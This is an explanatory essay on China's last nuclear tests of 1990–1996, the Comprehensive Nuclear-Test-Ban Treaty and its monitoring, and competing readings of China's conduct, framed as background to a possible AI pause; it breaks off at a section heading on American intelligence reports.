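# China's last nuclear tests, the 1996 test ban, and what they suggest about an AI pause

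## Nuclear tests, test bans and the road to 1996

In a nuclear test, a state sets off a nuclear explosion to learn whether a weapon design works. Governments carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades after 1945. Since September 1996 they have tested on only ten occasions, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna body that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) to take effect. China was the last of the five long-standing nuclear powers to stop. In *The Bomb is Back*, the nuclear policy analyst Zhao (2026) writes that the physicist Hui Zhang has reconstructed 46 Chinese tests between 1964 and 1996. Eleven of them took place between 1990 and 29 July 1996, while the other four powers were giving up testing. China began a moratorium on 30 July and signed the CTBT eight weeks later, but it has never ratified the treaty.

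### What designers learn from a test

The simplest nuclear weapons rely on fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. Each split releases two or three neutrons, and if on average more than one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction grows exponentially. In an implosion bomb, high explosive squeezes the metal until it is dense enough for this to happen. Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the first American hydrogen bomb, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Technology of Nuclear Weapons* that the number of neutrons doubles about every hundredth of a microsecond. Some 80 doublings, which take less than a microsecond, are enough to split a kilogram of metal and produce a yield, or energy release, equal to about 17 kilotons of TNT. Then the metal flies apart and the reaction stops. Nearly all the energy comes in the last few doublings, so a small fault in the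 squeezing can greatly reduce the yield.

Modern warheads also use fusion, the joining of light nuclei. In a technique called boosting, designers fill the hollow plutonium core with a gas of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. As the fission explosion starts, it heats the gas until some of it fuses and releases very energetic neutrons, which split much more of the surrounding plutonium. The fusion itself adds little energy, but boosting lets a small amount of plutonium release as much energy as a larger unboosted amount.

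In a two-stage, or thermonuclear, warhead, the boosted bomb is only the trigger, called the primary. Its X-rays compress a separate package of fusion fuel, called the secondary. If the boost gas burns badly, the primary may be too weak to set off the secondary, in which case a warhead built for hundreds of kilotons delivers a small fraction of that.

In the 1990s designers could calculate much of this chain, and they could observe its first steps by imploding inert metal and X-raying it. They could not make a full-size boosted primary burn in a laboratory. Garwin explained the difficulty in the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*: the gas must not mix uncontrollably with the metal under the force of the explosive, and whether it does may depend on the condition of the plutonium's surface. Designers tried to model boosting with computer codes,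 which they checked against nuclear tests.

The size of the explosion they needed depended on which step was in doubt. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), a study by the JASON group of scientists who advise the US government, estimated that a test must yield about 500 tons to show the boost gas igniting and beginning to burn. A designer can extrapolate from such a test, with some confidence, to the full yield of an identical primary. Tests of up to 100 tons reach only the fission that comes before boosting, and the group called them "at best a partial and possibly misleading performance indicator". Confirming the repair of a serious fault might require a test of more than about 10 kilotons, with the primary at full yield and the secondary burning. The group, of which Garwin was a member, concluded that the United States could nevertheless accept a complete ban. But its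 confidence rested on more than 1,000 American tests, about 150 of them on modern weapon types in the previous 20 years, and China had carried out less than a twentieth as many tests in total.

### Why small warheads need more testing

Miniaturisation means making a warhead small and light enough for a mobile or submarine-launched missile, or for several warheads to ride on one missile. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites figures attributed to China's Rocket Force for a missile with a range of 14,000 kilometres. It could carry one 1,600-kilogram warhead of 5.5 megatons, six 250-kilogram warheads of 650 kilotons each, or ten 165-kilogram warheads of 150 kilotons each. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but they illustrate the trade-off. Replacing the single warhead with ten hardly changes the weight on the missile and cuts total yield by almost three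 quarters, but raises the number of targets from one to ten.

Lighter warheads are less certain to work. The designer of a heavy bomb can put in more plutonium and explosive than the calculation requires, so the bomb will probably work even if the calculation is somewhat wrong. A light warhead has little to spare, and it relies on boosting. Drell and colleagues define the performance margin as the gap between the lowest yield a designer expects from the primary and the lowest yield the warhead needs. When that gap is narrow, an error that would not stop a heavy bomb from working causes the warhead to fail.

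In Garwin's rough ranking, a state could trust an untested gun-type uranium bomb, in which a propellant drives two pieces of metal together. It could trust an untested first-generation implosion bomb somewhat less, a boosted one less again, and a two-stage weapon hardly at all. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, agreed that a first bomb needs no test and estimated that a new warhead needs six or more. Garwin gave about six per model for the United States and, reportedly, 22 for France. None of these counts separates heavy warheads from light ones, so the claim that small designs need more tests rests on the reasoning about margins. The gap between the American and French figures also makes it hard to say how many new designs eleven tests should produce. They would cover nearly two at the American rate but only half of one at the French rate. The National Institute for Public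 Policy reports that Zhang describes two advanced warheads that China had developed and tested by 1996, though Chinese designers had begun work on miniaturisation long before 1990.

Fetter argued that the tests behind custom-made warheads for new American missiles were rarely necessary, because most of those missiles could have carried warheads already in the stockpile. That argument applies to a state that already has a suitable light warhead, but China was still developing one. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, a study for the US National Defense University, describes the tests of 1990 to 1996 as a rapid series to settle the warhead designs for two new missiles, the mobile DF-31 and the submarine-launched JL-2.

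A test ban lets a state keep its weapons and build more of them, but limits it to designs close to those it has already tested. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that nuclear powers under a ban can deploy with confidence only weapons "within the range of previously tested designs". Any state with an unfinished design therefore has a reason to finish testing it before the ban begins.

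### Moratorium, signature, ratification, entry into force

A moratorium is a government's promise to stop testing temporarily. It doesn't require agreement from other countries or approval from a parliament, and the government can withdraw it at will. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared one in July 1985, and the Soviet Union was testing again in 1987.

Signing a treaty is a public act towards other states, but it does not bind the signatory to the treaty's full terms. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote in its legislature. Some states sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States signed the CTBT in September 1996, and its Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records. Even a ratified treaty may have no legal force as a treaty until its own conditions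 for entry into force are met. For the CTBT, these include ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not ratified. The CTBTO counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in total.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it still has a duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which Kritsiotis quotes in full in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty’s Object and Purpose*. The state must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Lawyers find the rule unclear, and Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019) point out in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* that the article does not define its own limits or the consequences of a breach.

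The vagueness matters less than it might for nuclear testing, because the five powers, including China, said in a joint statement of 15 September 2016 that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose. A group of non-governmental organisations recalls the statement in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). So by its own stated view, China may not test, even though it has not ratified the treaty. But no state can demand an inspection of China's test site until the treaty is in force.

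### What the CTBT forbids, and how its monitoring network works

Article I of the CTBT, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), commits each party to set off no nuclear explosion, whether as a weapon test or for "any other" purpose, and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. It sets no yield below which explosions are allowed. Garwin read the negotiating record as excluding even a milligram of yield, a standard called zero yield, but the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion, and governments have since quarrelled over compliance. Activities that remain lawful, according to the National Research Council, include computer modelling, laboratory fusion and subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The CTBT also does not limit how many warheads or missiles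 a state may have.

To catch violations, the treaty provides for 337 facilities around the world, which the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* lists by type. Fifty primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, the main sign of an underground test. Eleven hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations detect very low-frequency waves in the air. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 laboratories help identify what they collect. By 30 June 2025, 301 of the 321 stations were in place, according to the CTBTO (2025). The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Within hours, the centre sends signatories the place, time, depth and strength of a suspicious event.

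Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive traces can prove the explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release none. The test ban's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but very small explosions can escape it. The National Research Council estimated that the primary seismic stations, as they stood in 2007, had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an ordinary underground explosion of about 90 tons in favourable hard rock in Asia, Europe or North Africa.

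### From the partial ban to China's signature

A 1963 treaty set the first limit on testing by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect on 10 October 1963, and the drafters of the CTBT later modelled their Article I on it, according to the US government's analysis of *Article I*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their tests underground. China stayed outside the treaty, exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

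The halts that isolated China came within two years of each other. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, and Britain, which used the American site in Nevada, last tested in November 1991. France suspended testing in April 1992, and the United States carried out its final test that September. *30 years later*, an anniversary account by the disarmament campaigner Hall (2026), dates a moratorium by all four to 1992 and describes it as unbroken, but France conducted another series of tests from September 1995 to January 1996.

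Formal talks on a complete ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that decides by consensus. The talks got a deadline in 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of the world not to acquire nuclear weapons, extended that treaty indefinitely on the understanding that negotiators would complete the test ban by 1996. Every government still testing then knew roughly when it would have to stop. According to Hall, China and France both announced that they needed some final tests to gather enough data to give up testing altogether.

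China conducted its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced the same day that a moratorium would start on 30 July. In its statement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication of 1 August 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1996), the government described the decision as a response to the appeals of non-nuclear states and a step towards disarmament. It also said that China had by then "established a capable and effective nuclear self-defense force". It did not mention data or unfinished designs. The Geneva talks ended in August without consensus, chiefly because of India's opposition, and supporters took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The CTBT opened for signature on 24 September, and China signed that day, second after the United States.

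China kept testing for nearly four years after the last American test, stopped when the treaty was almost ready, and signed at once. How far this generalises depends partly on whether it was peculiar to China. Zhao thinks China's nuclear path has been much less distinctive than its reputation for restraint suggests, and attributes that path to scarce resources, imitation of other powers, the influence of its weapons establishment and the instincts of individual leaders. Yet Zhao also describes how Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s, cancelled two types of battlefield warhead, and how the leadership did not deploy a neutron bomb it had successfully tested, though no treaty required either decision.

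Some governments and researchers now discuss an AI pause, an agreed or imposed halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI systems. China would be among the most important states for one. What do the events of 1990 to 1996 show about how China responds to a limit, and do they help predict what it would do before an AI pause?

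## Three readings of China's conduct

Officials and analysts mostly agree on what happened up to September 1996 but disagree about how to characterise China's conduct. Some describe a race followed by cheating, others a sacrifice by a weak power, and others the ordinary behaviour of a state with nuclear weapons. Each reading leads to a different forecast of how China will respond to the next proposed limit, so it helps to set out the argument for each and the claims it depends on.

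### China raced, then evaded the ban

Mark Schneider is a former Pentagon official who now works at the National Institute for Public Policy. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, treats the tests up to 1996 and the secret ones that the United States alleges since then as a single effort to catch up. Officials of the Trump administration have added their own charges. Put together, the argument runs:

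1. In 1992 China's nuclear weapons technology was inferior to that of the United States and Russia.
2. The United States stopped testing that year and has not improved the performance of its warheads since.
3. China went on testing at high yield until July 1996 and used those tests to develop small, modern warheads.
4. China signed the CTBT when it no longer needed tests of that size.
5. Since then it has secretly carried out smaller nuclear tests, knowing that they break its promises.
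6. Its warheads are now at least nearly as good as American and Russian ones.

On this reading, China hurries to advance before a limit takes effect, accepts the limit when it gives up little by doing so, and then cheats. A rival that keeps its word falls behind.

Schneider writes that it is "easy to win a race when only one party is racing", and blames American ideology for keeping the other party out. Schneider's essay only implies that China timed its signature, but The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) made an early version of that claim. The commentary assumed that China had signed because it foresaw a technical breakthrough that would let it do without tests. Its writer did not know what the breakthrough was, and thought China would probably resume testing because its weapons were still unfinished.

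Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that even if China already had what it needed in 1996, it had reason to risk cheating later because its needs have grown. Schneider concedes that tests of a few hundred tons are worth much less than full-size ones. But they are large enough to show boost gas starting to burn, and some battlefield weapons could be tested at or near their full yield. China could therefore have finished its missile warheads by 1996 and still have wanted small tests later, for weapons it had not yet designed.

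Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation of cheating official in a speech in Geneva, which the American delegation circulated in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said that China had conducted a nuclear test in June 2020, and that its army hid such tests because it recognised that they broke China's commitments. The accusation depends on both claims. If China hid explosions it believed to be forbidden, it acted in bad faith rather than merely understanding "zero yield" more loosely than other governments do.

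DiNanno's history differs from Schneider's, however. DiNanno granted that China still had a relatively small arsenal in 2010, in line with its approach since its programme began. That year the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, and DiNanno said that China used their restraint as an opportunity to expand. The two histories could both be right, because a state can perfect its designs in one decade and build warheads in large numbers two decades later. But Schneider accuses China of exploiting a limit that it was about to accept, while DiNanno accuses it of exploiting a limit that never applied to it. The tests of the 1990s are part of only Schneider's case.

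In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026), Christopher Ford, who did DiNanno's job in the first Trump administration, finds the accusation highly credible. He recommends that the United States make small tests of its own until its adversaries convince it that they have stopped. The alternative, in his words, is "unilaterally holding ourselves back while our nuclear adversaries advance".

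Someone who accepts this argument should expect China to prolong negotiations on the next limit until it finishes its most valuable work, then sign, and then keep working on a scale too small for outsiders to detect. They would want inspections from the first day and would advise other states not to stop before China does.

### A weaker power accepted a costly limit

The Chinese government presents its bomb as a weak country's response to threats. In its statement of 29 July 1996, which the IAEA circulated, it recalled more than a century of foreign aggression, followed by threats of nuclear war, and said that China had "no other alternative" but to build the bomb. It described its nuclear force as limited and solely for self-defence. It repeated its promises never to use nuclear weapons first and never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none, and added that no other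 nuclear power had made and kept such commitments.

The government then made five appeals to other countries. It asked the major nuclear powers to abandon nuclear deterrence and keep cutting their stockpiles. It asked all nuclear powers to match China's two promises and put them into legal form. It asked states with nuclear weapons on foreign soil to bring them home, and all countries not to deploy space weapons or missile defences that undermine strategic stability. Lastly, it asked all states to negotiate a convention to prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons completely. Other countries would have had to take most of these steps, since China said it had already made the promises and had never stationed nuclear weapons abroad.

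Chinese negotiators and some foreign scholars have supplied the rest of the argument:

1. China built nuclear weapons because stronger powers threatened it, and it built only what self-defence required.
2. A test ban stops every nuclear power from improving its weapons, so it costs most to a power whose weapons have the most room for improvement.
3. When China stopped, it had carried out only a small fraction as many tests as the United States.
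4. China stopped anyway, and signed a treaty that did not entirely satisfy it. It did so because non-nuclear states wanted a ban, because a ban served disarmament, and because China needed peace in order to develop its economy.
5. China has not tested since.

On this reading, China will accept and keep to a limit that falls harder on itself than on its rivals, if the limit serves disarmament and a peaceful environment.

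This account of China's motives comes largely from Zou Yunhua, who took part in the negotiations for China and described them in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998). Zou points out that China promised in October 1993 to help conclude the treaty by 1996, and did so. According to Zou, China announced its halt to testing partly to convince others that it would sign on time. Zou also says that Beijing had long put economic development ahead of its defence build-up, and that it accepted the final text as the best available after two and a half years of talks.

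*Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a paper from Stanford University's arms control centre, concludes that a ban would constrain China more than any other nuclear power. It bases this on a comparison of how mature the powers' programmes were and how well each had prepared to stop testing. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, compared 1,032 American tests with 45 Chinese ones in an article for the European Leadership Network, and inferred that the United States meant to preserve an overwhelming superiority in the number and quality of its weapons. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016), he called China, Britain and France "junior" nuclear powers and said the five powers meant to follow the test ban with a ban on producing plutonium and uranium for bombs, which would limit the number of weapons.

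China's small number of tests is presented as a sign of both restraint and disadvantage, and the two readings fit together badly. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) says that China has carried out the fewest tests of any nuclear-weapon state, and presents this as a sign that it does not want an arms race. (By Sha's count, Britain carried out just as many.) Sha presents the small number as a sign of disadvantage. But if China tested little because it wanted few tests, it gave up little by accepting the ban, which was a sacrifice only if China wanted more tests than it had managed to carry out. Schneider's side can read the government's description of its force in 1996 as "capable and effective" as an admission that the work was done. A defender of China would answer that a force can be good enough to deter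 an attack and still be much worse than its rivals' forces, and that a ban makes it harder to close the gap.

Independent scholars support the claim that China gave something up, but they are less sure why. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call the CTBT the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons capabilities. They find that China's military and weapons scientists had deep reservations, and they think China signed mainly because opposing a treaty backed by the developing world and the other nuclear powers would have damaged its image. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, a study of Chinese diplomacy between 1980 and 2000, stresses that Chinese officials gradually became more willing to accept limits on their own country as they spent more time in international security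 institutions.

The forecast depends on which of these motives was real. If the Chinese government acted on principle, it should accept any limit it considers a fair step towards disarmament. If it acted to protect its image, it should accept a limit only when refusing would isolate it, above all from developing countries. If Johnston is right, it would accept one only after years of taking part in talks. Under all three readings, one would expect China to bargain hard, as Zou says it did over inspections and over which other states had to join, and then to stop the activity being limited.

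### China acted as nuclear powers usually do

Both arguments so far treat China as unusual, either in its bad faith or in its restraint. Zhao rejects the claim of unusual restraint and gives reasons to doubt the claim of unusual bad faith. China's reputation for wisdom about nuclear weapons rests on Mao Zedong's remark that the bomb was a "paper tiger" and on its decades of keeping a small arsenal. Zhao answers that Stalin also belittled the bomb in public, which made sense while the United States had it and he did not. Mao compared competing with the superpowers in nuclear weapons to a beggar competing with a king over treasures. Zhao takes this as a comment on China's poverty rather than a theory of how many weapons are enough.

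Zhao's essay is about China's nuclear policy in general and does not discuss the 1996 halt or the CTBT. The first three premises below are Zhao's, and the last two extend that reasoning to testing.

1. China kept its arsenal small mainly because it could not afford to compete.
2. As it has grown richer, it has adopted forces and doctrines that it used to criticise in the United States and Russia.
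3. A secretive and much-honoured weapons establishment presses for more, and the leader of the day decides how far to indulge it.
4. Weapons establishments in other countries also want to complete their tests before a ban, and governments with unfinished work tend to let them.
5. In the early 1990s China had unfinished work.

China's last nuclear tests and its later signing of the test ban are what one should expect from a nuclear power in its position, and they show neither unusual bad faith nor unusual restraint.

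As an example of imitation, Zhao cites China's move towards launch-under-attack, a posture in which a state can fire its missiles after detecting an incoming strike but before the warheads land. China used to criticise the United States and Russia for this posture. Zhao also argues that China's centralised system may have more trouble controlling its weapons establishment than more democratic systems do, because state propaganda celebrates the scientists and secrecy protects them from criticism.

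Zhao also gives a reason to doubt that China stopped testing because non-nuclear states asked it to. In 2017 a large group of those states negotiated a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Like the other nuclear-armed states, China took no part in the talks and declined to join when the treaty came into force in 2021, even though a convention of that kind was the last of the five things its government had asked for in July 1996. Chinese officials could reply that they had asked for negotiations among all states, and the other nuclear powers stayed away. Even so, China did not respond to an appeal from non-nuclear states when the other nuclear powers ignored it too.

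Applying Zhao's general argument to testing relies on comparisons with other countries, of which France is the most useful. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, writes that China was "not ready to stop" during the negotiations, and counts six tests in the series with which France broke its moratorium. Both countries signed the treaty on the day it opened. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, both had also worked to prevent the talks from finishing before 1996. China wanted to continue testing, and France wanted to keep the option open until it had elected a new president. Still, only five states had to decide what to do before this deadline, a small sample for judging what nuclear powers "usually" do.

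Zhao's forces also work against each other. Poverty held the programme back, the weapons establishment pushed it on, and the leader could favour either side. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping told the armed forces to be patient. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, believes that a stronger arsenal will improve China's position, and Zhao sees few remaining barriers to what the military wants. An argument that involves so many forces can explain almost any outcome after the event, but it can give a firm forecast only when the strength of each force is known at the time.

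With that caveat, a person who accepts the argument would pay more attention to China's position before a new limit than to its declared principles. They would ask whether China is behind, whether it has valuable work close to completion and the money to finish it, and whether its leader cares about the result. If the answers are yes, they should expect China to rush, and they should expect the same of the United States or France in that position.

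### Where the accounts conflict

Schneider's argument in its strongest form assumes that China hurried because a test ban was approaching. But China could also have made the same tests in the same years because its new missiles needed warheads. In that case the ban only determined when the tests ended, and the episode shows little about how states react to a proposed limit. To tell these explanations apart, one needs to know whether China decided on the tests before or after a ban became likely.

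Even if China did rush, that may not have been unusual. If the other nuclear powers also crowded in tests before the limits they faced, China's haste would not set it apart, though anyone designing a limit would still have to expect a rush from every party. If most of them instead stopped early or slowed down, Zhao's general argument would not apply to testing, and Schneider's charge would look stronger.

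Schneider's side emphasises what China gained from its last tests, and the Chinese negotiators emphasise what it gave up by stopping. The two readings are compatible, since China may have completed the warheads it most wanted and lost every later design that would have needed a full-size test. Whether the ban was a "costly" limit therefore depends on what China would have gone on to test without it, not on whether China had finished something by 1996.

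China's failure to ratify fits all three accounts, but each explains it differently. Sha blames the United States and firmly believes that China would follow if the Americans ratified. A more suspicious observer would note that holding out helps China keep inspectors away from its test site. Zhao's general argument implies that China would wait because its main rival is waiting. American ratification would test these explanations, but the United States has not ratified.

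The sources disagree most directly about whether China has kept its word. The United States says that China tested in June 2020, and China's ambassador has rejected the charge (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). If the United States is right, the claim that China accepted a limit and kept to it is false, whatever its motives were in 1996. If China is right, half of Schneider's conclusion is wrong, but the other half, about the years before the signature, still stands. The argument from ordinary behaviour holds either way, since the United States also accuses Russia of secret tests.

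A Chinese denial could also be honest but mistaken. Zhao reports that Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, told a conference in 2019 that launch-on-warning would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Fu was apparently unaware that China was pursuing that capability. Zhao has found other senior diplomats who did not know of authoritative military documents on nuclear use. The diplomats who speak for China on its testing moratorium may therefore not know everything that happens at its test site.

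## Did the coming ban make China test faster?

In 1986, ten years before China signed a test ban, three of its weapon designers warned the Communist Party's leaders that a ban might come before China had a finished small warhead. They asked for more tests, and the leaders approved faster testing. The pace did not rise until 1992, when it roughly doubled from its 1980s level. That only brought it back to the pace of the 1960s and 1970s.

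### The warning of 1986

China carried out five tests between October 1982 and December 1984. Its designers were developing both a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, and smaller warheads for missiles. Both needed a smaller primary, so the designers combined the research to save money. Ray, who reconstructed these years from Chinese biographies and memoirs, reports that the test of 19 December 1984 proved the principles they had set out to prove. The device was not yet a usable weapon. China then carried out no tests for 30 months.

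Two changes in Beijing coincided with the pause. Deng Xiaoping expected ten to fifteen years of peace, cut the armed forces by a million people and moved money into civilian industry. In September 1985 the neutron bomb's main champion, the defence minister Zhang Aiping, retired from the party's leading bodies. The Soviet moratorium of July 1985 to February 1987 also overlapped with the pause but cannot have started it, because China had already gone seven months without a test when the moratorium began. Long gaps between tests were also normal for China at the time, with almost two years between those of October 1980 and October 1982.

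The Soviet moratorium did frighten the designers, who worried that President Ronald Reagan would accept Gorbachev's challenge to sign a treaty banning all tests. In 1986 Yu Min, who led the theoretical work, wrote two reports to the new director of the Ninth Academy, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Yu pointed out that after ten years of research on miniaturisation, the academy still had to turn its designs into weapons.

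Deng Jiaxian, a former director of the academy, was dying of cancer that year. He called Yu and a younger colleague, Hu Side, to his hospital bed, and the three wrote a report to the party's Central Committee. They argued that the other nuclear powers might soon no longer need tests and that political pressure for a ban could then grow, so China should speed up its testing and complete a miniaturised warhead before that happened. They bypassed the bureaucracy and used personal contacts to get the report to Deng Xiaoping. The Central Committee approved it and provided the money.

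There are reasons to be careful with this story. The biographies Ray relies on began to appear in 2000, soon after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and Ray notes that they all stress Chinese self-reliance. They were also meant to honour their subject. The designers had lost their patron and were competing for a shrinking budget, so warning of a ban was also a way to ask for funds. But the leaders acted on the warning, and nobody has explained why the biographers would falsely give the ban as the motive.

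The report is also evidence that China decided on its tests before a ban became likely. In 1986 a ban was only a possibility, and formal negotiations were eight years away.

The first tests after the approval completed older work. On 5 June 1987 China set off a large underground explosion, which Ray presumes was the final test of a smaller warhead for the DF-5, its long-range missile. On 29 September 1988 it successfully tested the neutron bomb. In 1989 a small group of designers proposed a new type of warhead, and Ray links the eleven tests of the final series to that plan.

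### The final series, test by test

Two lists cover the whole series. *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia, 1997), a study for the US Congress, used dates and yields from the CIA, which had taken them from open sources, mainly press reports. It filled most of the gaps with estimates from seismic waves. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) bases its list on what Chinese scientists told Danny Stillman, an intelligence official at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who toured China's nuclear sites in 1990. Reed, a former weapon designer and US Air Force secretary, says leaders of the Chinese academy confirmed the results in 2005. The table gives yields from both lists, in kilotons, and the purposes as Reed reports them.

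| Date | Yield, CIA or seismic estimate | Yield, from Chinese scientists | Presumed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1990 | 11.5 | 10–50, most likely 10 | Probably a Pakistani version of a 1966 Chinese bomb |
| 16 Aug 1990 | 189 | 200 | Reduced-yield test related to a device of 1980 |
| 21 May 1992 | 700–1,800 | 420 | Reduced-yield test related to the same 1980 device |
| 25 Sept 1992 | 15 | 10 | Reduced-yield test with a more sophisticated primary |
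| 5 Oct 1993 | 20–40 | 40–50 | Follow-up to September 1992, with the first use of insensitive explosive |
| 10 June 1994 | 10–40 | 50 | Safety and reliability |
| 7 Oct 1994 | 40–150 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 15 May 1995 | 40–150 | 140 | Safety and reliability |
| 17 Aug 1995 | 20–80 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 8 June 1996 | 20–80 | 5 and 90 (two devices) | Both devices probably used insensitive explosive |
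| 29 July 1996 | 1–5 | 10 | Possibly a last safety test of insensitive explosive |

Insensitive explosive is very hard to set off by accident, for instance in a fire or a plane crash. If Reed's entry for May 1990 is right, China conducted the first test of the series for Pakistan, and that test had nothing to do with China's own designs or a coming ban.

The purposes of the later tests are in dispute. Several Chinese sources told Stillman or Reed that China had finished developing its stockpile with the test of September 1992, and that the seven tests after it concerned engineering, safety and reliability. Hui Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) leads to a different conclusion. It uses Chinese-language sources that earlier researchers had not analysed to work out the purpose of each test. According to Schneider's summary of the warhead findings,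 Zhang identifies one new warhead tested in 1992 and a still lighter one developed between 1992 and 1996. A test in 1996 and several before it were for the lighter warhead. Xue Bencheng, one of its chief designers, called the 1996 test "a great spanning leap".

Medalia reached a similar view without any Chinese sources. Among tests of up to about 100 kilotons, most between 1972 and 1992 had yielded 10 kilotons or less, but after 1992 the yields rose well above 20, which suggested that China was testing complete small warheads. China had also moved most of its testing from mountain tunnels to vertical shafts. A tunnel has room for side chambers, where engineers can expose equipment to radiation and recover it afterwards. A shaft is much less suitable for that, so Medalia thought the shaft tests of the 1990s had very probably served weapon design.

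The two accounts may be partly compatible, since insensitive explosive releases less energy than the ordinary kind and switching to it usually requires a new primary. Where they conflict, Zhang's is more convincing. Chinese scientists talking to American visitors had good reason to describe their late tests as safety work, which attracts less criticism than new weapons, whereas Xue was describing an achievement.

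### Why the totals and yields differ

Sources that agree on the eleven dates still give different totals for the whole programme. Medalia's list has 45 entries, including 13 September 1979, when a bomb's parachute failed to open and the device hit the ground without a nuclear yield. Reed reaches 46, the same total as Zhang, by counting 8 June 1996 twice, because China set off two devices at once that day, far enough apart not to disturb each other. In October 1994 CIA analysts described the latest explosion as China's 40th warhead test, but it is the 41st on the list the agency drew up in December 1996. Leaving out the 1979 failure gives the lower number.

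Wikipedia's *List of nuclear weapons tests of China* gives a total of 47 but notes that most listings show 45. The difference may come from an explosion that other compilers reject. Wm. Robert Johnston's *Database of nuclear tests, China-PRC* (2009) uses special codes for multiple detonations and for tests missing from some listings. One of its sources is a November 1995 CIA periodical, in which analysts discussed a likely Chinese nuclear test in early September 1995 and offered three possible explanations for it. The agency's December 1996 list does not include this test. If it took place, the final series had twelve dates.

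The yield estimates differ for another reason. Outsiders usually estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its seismic magnitude, which rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. The CIA's upper figure of 5 kilotons for 29 July 1996 and Reed's figure of 10 therefore correspond to magnitudes less than a quarter of a unit apart, and local rock can easily account for that much. Most of the tests of the 1990s took place in shafts drilled through water-saturated granite, but the last one was in a mountain tunnel. Dry or broken rock transmits less of an explosion's energy as seismic waves, so an analyst who assumes solid wet rock will underestimate the yield.

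But the CIA probably overestimated the largest test of the series, on 21 May 1992. Its range starts at 700 kilotons, whereas Reed's figure is 420. Schneider, citing Zhang's book, reports that the new warhead tested in 1992 yielded 425 kilotons, almost certainly in the same explosion. Reed's and Zhang's figures both come from Chinese accounts, so their agreement is not independent proof, but Chinese scientists had better instruments for measuring the yield than foreign seismologists did.

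### How much faster?

Of the 45 tests on Medalia's list, China made 27 from 1964 to 1980 (1.6 per calendar year), seven from 1981 to 1989 (0.8), and eleven from 1990 to 1996 (1.6). China therefore tested about twice as often after 1989 as it had in the 1980s, but no faster than it had before 1981. At the pace of the 1980s, it would have made five or six tests after 1989 instead of eleven. The rate for the last period changes a little with the counting rules, falling to 1.4 without the supposed Pakistani device and rising to 1.9 with two devices on 8 June 1996 and the doubtful test of September 1995.

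Medalia notes that testing picked up from 1992, as a ban became plausible and then probable, but finds the rate "well within the historical rate". Kulacki (2019), in *China's Nuclear Arsenal*, writes that China accelerated during the treaty negotiations to finish testing a smaller warhead. Both are right, because China's six tests in the three years from 1994 to 1996 were more than the five in the previous four years, but fewer than the eight in the three years from 1976 to 1978, when no ban was in sight.

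Averages over long periods also hide when testing sped up. After the Central Committee approved faster testing in 1986, China tested four times from 1987 to 1991, or 0.8 times a year, which was no faster than before. It did not test in 1989 or 1991. From 21 May 1992 until its last test, it tested every 6.3 months on average.

China had tested that fast before, with an average interval of 6.6 months during the burst of 1982 to 1984. Measuring from the first test of a burst to the last overstates the pace, but it does so for both bursts. After May 1992, however, China stopped taking long pauses between tests. Between October 1980 and May 1992, it went more than fifteen months without a test five times. Afterward, its longest wait was just over a year.

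### What American intelligence reported

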